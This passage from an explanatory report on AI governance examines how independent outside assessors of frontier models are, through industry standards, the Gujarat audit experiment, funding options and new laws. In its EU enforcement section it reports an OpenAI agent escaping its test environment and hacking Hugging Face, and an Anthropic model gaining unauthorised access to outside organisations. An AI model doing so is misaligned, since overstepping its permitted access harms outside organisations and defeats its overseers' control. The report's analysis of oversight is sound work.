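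The newer agreements give the assessors more freedom to explain what they had to leave out. Apollo Research can say how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

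Developers can also ask for time to fix findings before assessors publish them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include such a delay. Security researchers often allow one so that attackers cannot exploit a flaw before it is fixed. A delay makes less sense when the finding is that a model is in the wrong tier, since knowing this does not help an attacker much and the public has an interest in hearing it promptly.

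METR's team embedded at Anthropic works without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). An early result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was able to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

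This improves on a veto because Anthropic could not suppress the conclusions. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts cannot check whether METR chose the right one, so they have to trust its judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

### Whether a finding can change a tier or stop a release

None of these assessors can move a model to a different tier or halt its release. METR gave its opinion on GPT-5.6 Sol and the Critical threshold, but under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

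Outside advice can still change what a developer does. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, in 2025, OpenAI retrained a version to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR and other outsiders reviewed the method. OpenAI changed the process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. ISO 26262 has a similar rule for departures from its table of independence, but it also requires someone to evaluate the reasons.

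Transluce has unusually direct access to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees release decisions. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can also raise disputes about access or redactions with it. The committee does not have to act on the findings, but executives cannot withhold them from it.

METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026, five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR may have helped to persuade the company, but this is hard to establish because both may have drawn the same conclusion from the same data.

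Some critics think such arrangements cannot restrain a developer at all. The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

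Gyges is right about authority, but METR has some leverage because a company cannot revoke a published report and would attract attention if it ended METR's access after a critical one. This leverage is probably weakest when a developer is under the most commercial pressure, which is also when an outside check would be most useful.

Another difficulty with letting assessors block a release is that they would often have only a judgement to offer against a frontier model, and the developer could reply with a different one. An assessor who rejects a shutdown valve, by contrast, can point to a required response time that it fails to meet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because developers do not make standardised safety claims and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of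 losing control of AI.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that developers state specific safety claims and assessors try to verify or falsify them. It will apply a version of this at OpenAI, where one of the claims is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls. Apollo Research also concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

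### Separate organisations that can only advise

Most of these assessors would reach the highest of IEC 61508's three degrees of independence. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the UK institute all have their own management and are separate from the organisations that build the models, and this remains true of METR when its staff work in Anthropic's office.

Goodfire is the exception because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. Goodfire will also help debug training. IEC requires even an independent person to be separate from the activities under assessment, so Goodfire could not independently assess a training run it had helped debug, even though it is a separate company.

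| Engagement | Likely degree under IEC 61508 | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Independent organisation | Can redact its own information or leave silently, but has no veto |
| METR, review of Anthropic's report | Independent organisation | Can redact or veto, but did neither |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Independent organisation | Must approve the text |
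| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Independent organisation | Can redact, but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Independent organisation | Can request redactions and must confirm what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Independent organisation | Can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| METR, embedded at OpenAI | Independent organisation | Can request redactions |
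| Goodfire at OpenAI | None for training that it helps to debug | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| UK AI Security Institute, testing for OpenAI | Independent organisation | OpenAI decides which findings to include in its own reports |

The outside assessors have nearly the same degree of independence, but the developer's control ranges from redaction to a veto. IEC's independence categories do not show whether an assessor can see enough to reach a conclusion, whether it can publish that conclusion, or whether it can make anyone act on it.

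The UK institute is a government body, so it is further from OpenAI's management than any private assessor. OpenAI gave its outside testers early versions of the o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch, so they could have found a problem before launch. But the institute is not a regulator, and OpenAI says it reports testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which OpenAI itself decides.

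An assessor under IEC 61508 also gives only a recommendation, so the lack of a veto over releases does not by itself make METR or the UK institute weaker. The difference is that clause 8 of the standard fixes the assessment's latest date, the assessors' access and their say over the plan, while the frontier developers in these arrangements negotiated most of the equivalent terms themselves. If one of the four companies had left METR's pilot partway through, the public report would have covered the other three, and readers would not have known that a fourth had taken part.

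## What makes an assessor independent in practice

An assessor can meet IEC 61508's highest degree of independence and still need the developer's permission to publish, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. IEEE 1012, an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard for checking software, is more specific about what an assessor has to control.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

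In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) divides independence in verification and validation into three parts. (The edition now in force, from IEEE (2024), also covers hardware and whole systems.)

Technical independence means the people checking the software took no part in developing it, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tests and tools. They may share a compiler or an expensive simulator with the developers, but they normally have to test the shared tool first, because a fault in it could hide the same error from both groups.

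Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the check. That organisation decides which parts of the software to examine, by what methods and when. It sends its findings to the developers and the project's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

Financial independence means that the developers do not control the budget for the check and so cannot divert the money halfway through. This matters because, as the National Academies explained in a 1993 study of the Space Shuttle's software, large changes and tight deadlines are a reason to check more but can also push managers to check less to save time and money.

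IEEE then grades five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation does the checking | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified: the checkers report to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated: a separate organisation works alongside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
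| Internal: the developer uses its own staff | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded: the developer's staff check mainly that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

AI companies use "embedded" differently from IEEE. METR's team in Anthropic's offices belongs to a separate organisation with its own funds, so it is closest to IEEE's integrated form. That form lets checkers comment on unfinished work, but they may also pick up the developers' assumptions.

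For AI models, technical independence requires the means to run a test as well as the skill to design one. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use this case to distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computing power, funding and model access the test needs. Of the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, those with authority over only the design achieved at most partial independence. They also rate a provider's computing credits below a grant, because the provider can withdraw them. OpenAI could likewise withdraw the free use of models it offers its assessors as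 payment.

### Selection and power over release

IEEE's three parts of independence do not cover who chooses the assessor. In the modified arrangement, the main contractor chooses the assessor, but IEEE attributes the loss of independence to the reporting line. An assessor may hope to be chosen again even if the company never interferes with its budget or report.

They also leave out the power to block a product's release after a bad finding. Even an I3 assessor under ISO 26262 can only recommend rejection.

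That makes five components, and an assessor can have any one of them without the other four. Suppose a frontier developer wants someone to check whether a model could help make a biological weapon:

| Component | What it requires | An assessor with only this component |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Own people, methods and tests | A contractor brings its own biology tests, but the developer hires it, pays it, limits its scope and edits its report |
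| Managerial | Own scope, schedule and reporting line | An employee decides what to examine and reports directly to the board, but relies on the developers' test results and on a budget that the head of research controls |
| Financial | A budget outside the developer's control | A grant-funded university laboratory, invited by the developer, runs the developer's questions and returns the scores |
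| Selection | Someone other than the developer makes the choice | A regulator names the assessor, but the developer pays it, sets its scope and supplies the results |
| Power over release | A bad finding can stop the model | An executive who helped design the tests must approve every release |

In practice, assessors are usually independent in some respects but not others. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves each member of its team. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's financial regulator can appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm, but the firm has to pay. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision on release but is employed by the company.

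### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these distinctions matter comes from audits of factory pollution. In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, usually a private firm.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could bar those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Despite these safeguards, auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

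Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
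- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges that could not audit these plants themselves made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously, with 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements.

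Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points:

0.234 ÷ 0.288 = 0.81, or a reduction of about 80%

Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

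The plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The fall was largest at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, but the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the average effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

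### Which change did the work

Every plant in the treatment group received all the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test the changes separately, and some would probably have failed alone. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a firm known for leniency would have won more business even if a central fund paid it. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had not covered the cost of taking samples.

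When pay began to depend on accuracy, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. Near the end of the experiment, auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where they had not expected checks. Neither of these clues comes from a randomised comparison.

Both clues suggest that checking the auditors mattered in its own right. Of the five components of independence, the package changed selection and financial independence. The auditors kept the same reporting format and gained no power to close a plant. Repeating their measurements shows whether they are accurate, whatever their ties, so it is not a component of independence. A scheme that assigned and paid AI assessors independently but never checked their work would leave out a part of the package that may have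 been essential.

### How far the result applies to frontier AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors or countries. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that belonging to a separate organisation is not enough to make an assessor independent in practice. Gujarat's auditors all worked for outside firms, which would normally satisfy IEC 61508's highest degree of independence. Under the old rules, their reports were still close to useless.

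The remedy would be hard to copy, partly because frontier AI has so few assessors. In the first year in Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated in January that the organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. These organisations also focus on different risks. Apollo Research mainly studies deception, while SecureBio studies biological risks. A random draw could assign the wrong specialist, and a draw among two or three suitable groups would keep pairing the same assessors with the same developers.

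The lack of agreed measurements is a bigger obstacle. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap is a sign that something is wrong. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. If two assessors' estimates differed that much, no one could tell from the numbers whether either assessor had skewed theirs.

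Shared methods are only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies, published guidance for outside evaluators in July. UK AISI, the British member, says this was the network's first best-practice document and reports that members still had open questions about how to evaluate AI agents.

It may be possible to check assessors without agreed measurements. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, an oversight body could give an assessor a model with a planted flaw. Kalkar and colleagues suggest something similar, based on the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories take. They would mix the tests into routine work so that evaluators did not know which cases were real. An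 assessor who finds planted flaws might still miss an unfamiliar one, but repeated failures to find planted flaws would be informative.

The drop in factory pollution also depended on the regulator acting on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants in the sample. More honest reports about AI models might not change developers' behaviour without comparable consequences.

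### Alternatives to payment by the developer

Credit ratings show the danger of letting companies choose and pay their own assessors. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for a security from one agency could go to another. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

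Other professions try to limit an auditor's dependence on any one client, often to 10% or 15% of the auditor's total fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that such limits would work for frontier AI. If all clients paid equally, an assessor would need ten clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit. Only twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025. An assessor could take on other work, but selling advice to the companies it assesses would create a new conflict of interest.

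Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives: payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, payment by businesses that use the models, an industry-wide levy, or a mixture. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate findings. But Koivula and Tlaie note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that AI risks can be systemic and global, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. They think relying on insurers would require strong liability laws. Even then, an insurer's losses stop at the limit of its policy, so it would have less reason to investigate the worst catastrophes.

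A regulator's fund would separate assessors from developers more completely, but it would need staff who could judge the assessors' work and a law to collect the money. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps can affect government bodies. Salary caps would be a particular problem because developers pay so well.

Business users such as hospitals and banks want models that work, but they rarely have access to the developer's internal information. Each could also wait for another customer to pay for an assessment, and they would have little reason to fund assessments of models that a developer uses only internally. Because they have a user's interest in the result, their assessors would be closer to second parties than third parties.

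**An industry levy** would be cheap for the developers. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They put capital spending at the top companies between $19 billion and $100 billion:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

Pooling money among competitors can raise antitrust concerns, so an independent nonprofit would run the fund. The bigger problem with a voluntary levy is that companies can stop paying it. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. US law, by contrast, requires public companies to fund the body that oversees their auditors.

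Mixed funding would reduce dependence on any one source. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US government and the motor industry, and has independent committees to evaluate its projects. This approach requires some public money and an extra layer of administration to keep funders from influencing the findings.

An assessor's independence may depend less on who pays than on who chooses the assessor. Drug companies pay fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but they cannot take a rejected drug to a more lenient agency. An AI developer could likewise pay for its own assessment if someone else chose the assessor and fixed the fee in advance. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. In November, Kalkar and colleagues still found that frontier companies choose and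 pay for their own evaluations.

### Whether outsiders miss more

A common objection to independent assessment is that outsiders miss more because they know less about the system. IEEE accepts part of this, saying that developers use the internal arrangement when their staff's knowledge of the system matters more than an outsider's objectivity. An engineer who has worked on a model for a year may notice an odd test result that an outsider would accept. Outsiders also often work under poor conditions. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that AI developers restrict their access and set very short deadlines.

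NASA has found advantages in an outside view. It reports in its software assurance handbook that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well after both had entered operation, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on them. New tools, methods and perspectives revealed faults that could have endangered the crew. This evidence comes from NASA's own independent verification programme, which has an interest in being seen as useful, and it is not a controlled comparison with insiders.

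In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more accurately when their incentives changed, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. College staff on short visits found violations that the regular auditors had left out. But measuring smoke takes much less inside knowledge than judging a frontier model, so the experiment answers the objection only where assessors know the truth, or could easily find it, and have a reason not to report it.

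Outside assessors are limited largely by a lack of access, which a developer can provide without taking control of the assessment. METR found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had shown it details of the follow-up conversations. Insiders had the same information and had not corrected the mistake. With only the published report, METR would probably have missed it too.

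Long periods of close access bring a different risk. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. They found that better incentives can still change what auditors report, but the auditors they studied spent only about three days a year at each plant. Evaluators who spend months in a developer's office may form much stronger ties.

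Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period. Rotation is not enough by itself, since false reports were common under Gujarat's old system despite its three-year limit. Knowledge is also lost each time the assessor changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should hold no shares directly in the company they assess, but that its recent employees could work under them on narrow technical questions. A former insider could then point out where to look, while someone with no stake in the company decided what the evidence meant.

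## What laws and official codes require

The outside assessors in the previous two sections mostly work under terms they negotiated with the developers. Legislators can also set those terms by law. By December 2026, the European Union and three US states had adopted laws on frontier developers, and the US government had used export controls to restrict a release. These regimes differ in whether anyone outside the company must check a tier determination, whether that duty grows with the risk, and who can overrule the developer.

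### Systemic-risk models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing this threshold. They can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

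An outsider therefore makes the final decision on this classification, which starts from a quantity that engineers can count. But the class is very broad, and the Act does not divide it into capability tiers. It includes equally large models whether or not they can help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers of all these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

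The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act. Developers that do not sign it must show compliance another way. Signatories define their own risk tiers, determine which tier each model falls into, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They send their framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

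### The code's rule on external evaluators

Signatories must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, according to the code's wording as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, reports discussions during drafting about removing this requirement.

According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security rules. In return, the developer should give them adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought, its internal activations, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access goes well beyond the Frontier Model Forum's advice to share the minimum information necessary.

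A developer can skip the external evaluation in two cases, one of which is when it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Only a few hundred specialists work in the field, so a developer could plausibly claim this, particularly when the risk is unusual or the schedule is tight.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, the comparison depends partly on benchmark scores. The exception can avoid repeat testing that seems wasteful, such as when a slightly faster version of an externally tested model scores about the same on biology questions. But the developer makes the comparison first, and a mistaken finding of similarity removes the evaluators who might have caught the mistake. ISO 26262 requires an I3 review of a carmaker's similar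 judgement, whereas the code leaves it to the AI Office to challenge the developer's claim.

Even where the exceptions do not apply, the evaluators only have to test the model. Unlike an assessor under IEC 61508, they do not have to agree with the tier the developer chooses or say whether its threshold is in the right place. The duty is also the same for every model that needs it, so a model far above a weapons threshold does not require a more independent evaluator than one just below it.

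### The AI Office's own powers

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be substantial:

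0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

These powers let an official body overrule a developer, which none of the private assessors can do, but their use is discretionary. The Commission does not have to examine a model before release, and a developer does not have to wait for its approval. Capacity is also limited. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegated engineers had 45 and still missed the problem with MCAS.

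The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the requests as a first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It also reports that the office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked about security, monitoring and external evaluation.

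Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, partly because its duties cover models that a provider places on the EU market and may not extend to an accident during a developer's own testing. If the Act does not apply, the Commission's powers would be weakest over models that a company uses only internally.

### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products for particular uses, such as ranking job applicants or recognising faces. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. In some cases this requires a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products and that must be independent of the provider. In others, the provider checks its own quality system and technical documents, a procedure called internal control. Under the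 text adopted in 2024, the main cases are:

| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | The provider, by internal control |
| Remote face recognition that fully follows official European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Remote face recognition where such standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
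| AI in a medical device whose own law requires outside assessment | A notified body, under that law |

The rule for face recognition resembles IEC 61508, which includes a lack of standardised design features among five factors that favour a more independent assessor. In both cases, outside assessors matter more when there is no agreed standard to check against. Frontier models have few such standards, so the same reasoning would favour outside assessment for them.

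A notified body also has more power than an assessor under IEC 61508, because the provider cannot lawfully put the product on the market if the body refuses a certificate. However, the provider still chooses and pays the notified body, which weakens the body's independence.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider can conclude that a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is not high-risk because it does not significantly affect anyone's health, safety or rights. The provider must document its reasons, and national authorities can re-examine the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. No independent reviewer has to check the reasons first, whereas ISO 26262 requires an independent review of the hazard analysis.

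The requirements are somewhat lopsided, since a face-recognition system may need a certificate from outside the company before it goes on sale, but a general-purpose model that could help make a biological weapon does not. The Commission can still act against such a model later.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. According to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but the state does not set any.

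The framework must also describe the developer's approach to using third parties. The law does not require developers to use them, so on a literal reading a developer could explain that it relies on its own staff. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which third parties took part, but it could lawfully report that none did.

SB 53 makes two of the practices from earlier sections riskier for developers. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though no one has to evaluate the justification. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework,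 but no official can use SB 53 to stop a release. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.005% of that revenue.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and the law does not require it to check them.

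In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) describes the statute's design as trusting companies to manage the risks and empowering government to verify their claims. For tier determinations, the statute relies much more on trust than on verification. Ziosi concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law because the legislature rewrote it to match California's definitions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omitted the third-party audit in earlier drafts. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers set their own thresholds, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and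 $3 million for each later one.

The main difference is that New York creates a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers share the office's costs, much as under the industry levy Koivula and Tlaie propose, except that payment is compulsory. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, counts this rulemaking authority among the act's main features. The office could use this authority to learn more about how developers determine their tiers, but the act does not mention a power to change a developer's determination.

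Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They use these consequences only to define what the developer has to write about, whereas IEC 61508 uses consequences to determine how independent an assessor must be.

### Illinois's annual audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from asking companies to document their risk management to asking them to show that it works.

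The rule is in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The revenue and computing thresholds are the same as California's. On the five components of independence from the previous section, the law does the following:

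| Component | What Illinois requires |
|---|---|
| Technical | Demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety |
| Managerial | Access to all materials reasonably necessary and a prescribed list of contents for the report |
| Financial | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result |
| Selection | The developer chooses the auditor |
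| Power over release | None |

These terms are better than most that private assessors have negotiated. An Illinois auditor's report must be published, with a summary of the findings, within 30 days of the developer receiving it. The developer can redact the report only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets and public safety, and must describe each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It can also require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict the notes they take.

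The Gujarat experiment suggests that audits under this law could also produce false reports. The developer still picks and pays the auditor, as the factories did, and the law requires nothing like the repeat measurements that exposed false reports in Gujarat. Even with a ban on payment by results, an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to please the developer.

The audit's scope is even narrower. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors confirm compliance with the companies' own standards. For example, under the framework of the pathogen model's developer, discussed earlier, the chief executive decides the tier after a review of the tests. If the staff ran the tests and the chief executive read the review, the company complied, even if the conclusion was wrong. In IEC 61508's terms, this is closer to an audit of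 procedures than to an assessment. An auditor could object to the conclusion if the framework set a precise threshold and the test scores were clearly above it.

Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for a later one. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that makes fewer specific commitments is less likely to violate them.

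Annual audits also lag behind the pace of releases, so an auditor might examine a decision about a model that customers stopped using months earlier. The requirement is based on revenue, so a developer with revenue of $501 million needs an audit and one with $499 million does not, regardless of how dangerous their models are.

### Registering the auditors

Two California laws of September 2026 address AI auditors rather than developers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" and that AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The article calls these "audit requirements", but the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes that bill as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill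 to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that AB 1405 bars anyone unregistered from conducting an AI audit, and that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license such auditors.

California will regulate auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois does require developers to hire auditors, whom it does not license but tells to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". However, as Cotra argues, the field has no settled methods. California's working groups could supply some before the first Illinois audits in 2028.

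### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The United States has no federal law on capability tiers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what the government tests or what counts as a bad result.

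Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted without waiting for the voluntary process. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that a particular item now needs an export licence (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could no longer provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own employees, without a licence. The company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were American.

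The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* relays Anthropic's account that officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the misuse safeguards. If so, the dispute was about whether the safeguards were adequate, not which tier the models belonged in. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that no such review was necessary.

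The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026), and access to Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Because no standard had been published, outsiders could not check whether the new safeguards met one.

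DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, although the model broke no announced rule. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the overall result a licensing system in practice.

US officials kept two models off the market for more than two weeks without using a public scale or naming an independent assessor.

### How the regimes compare

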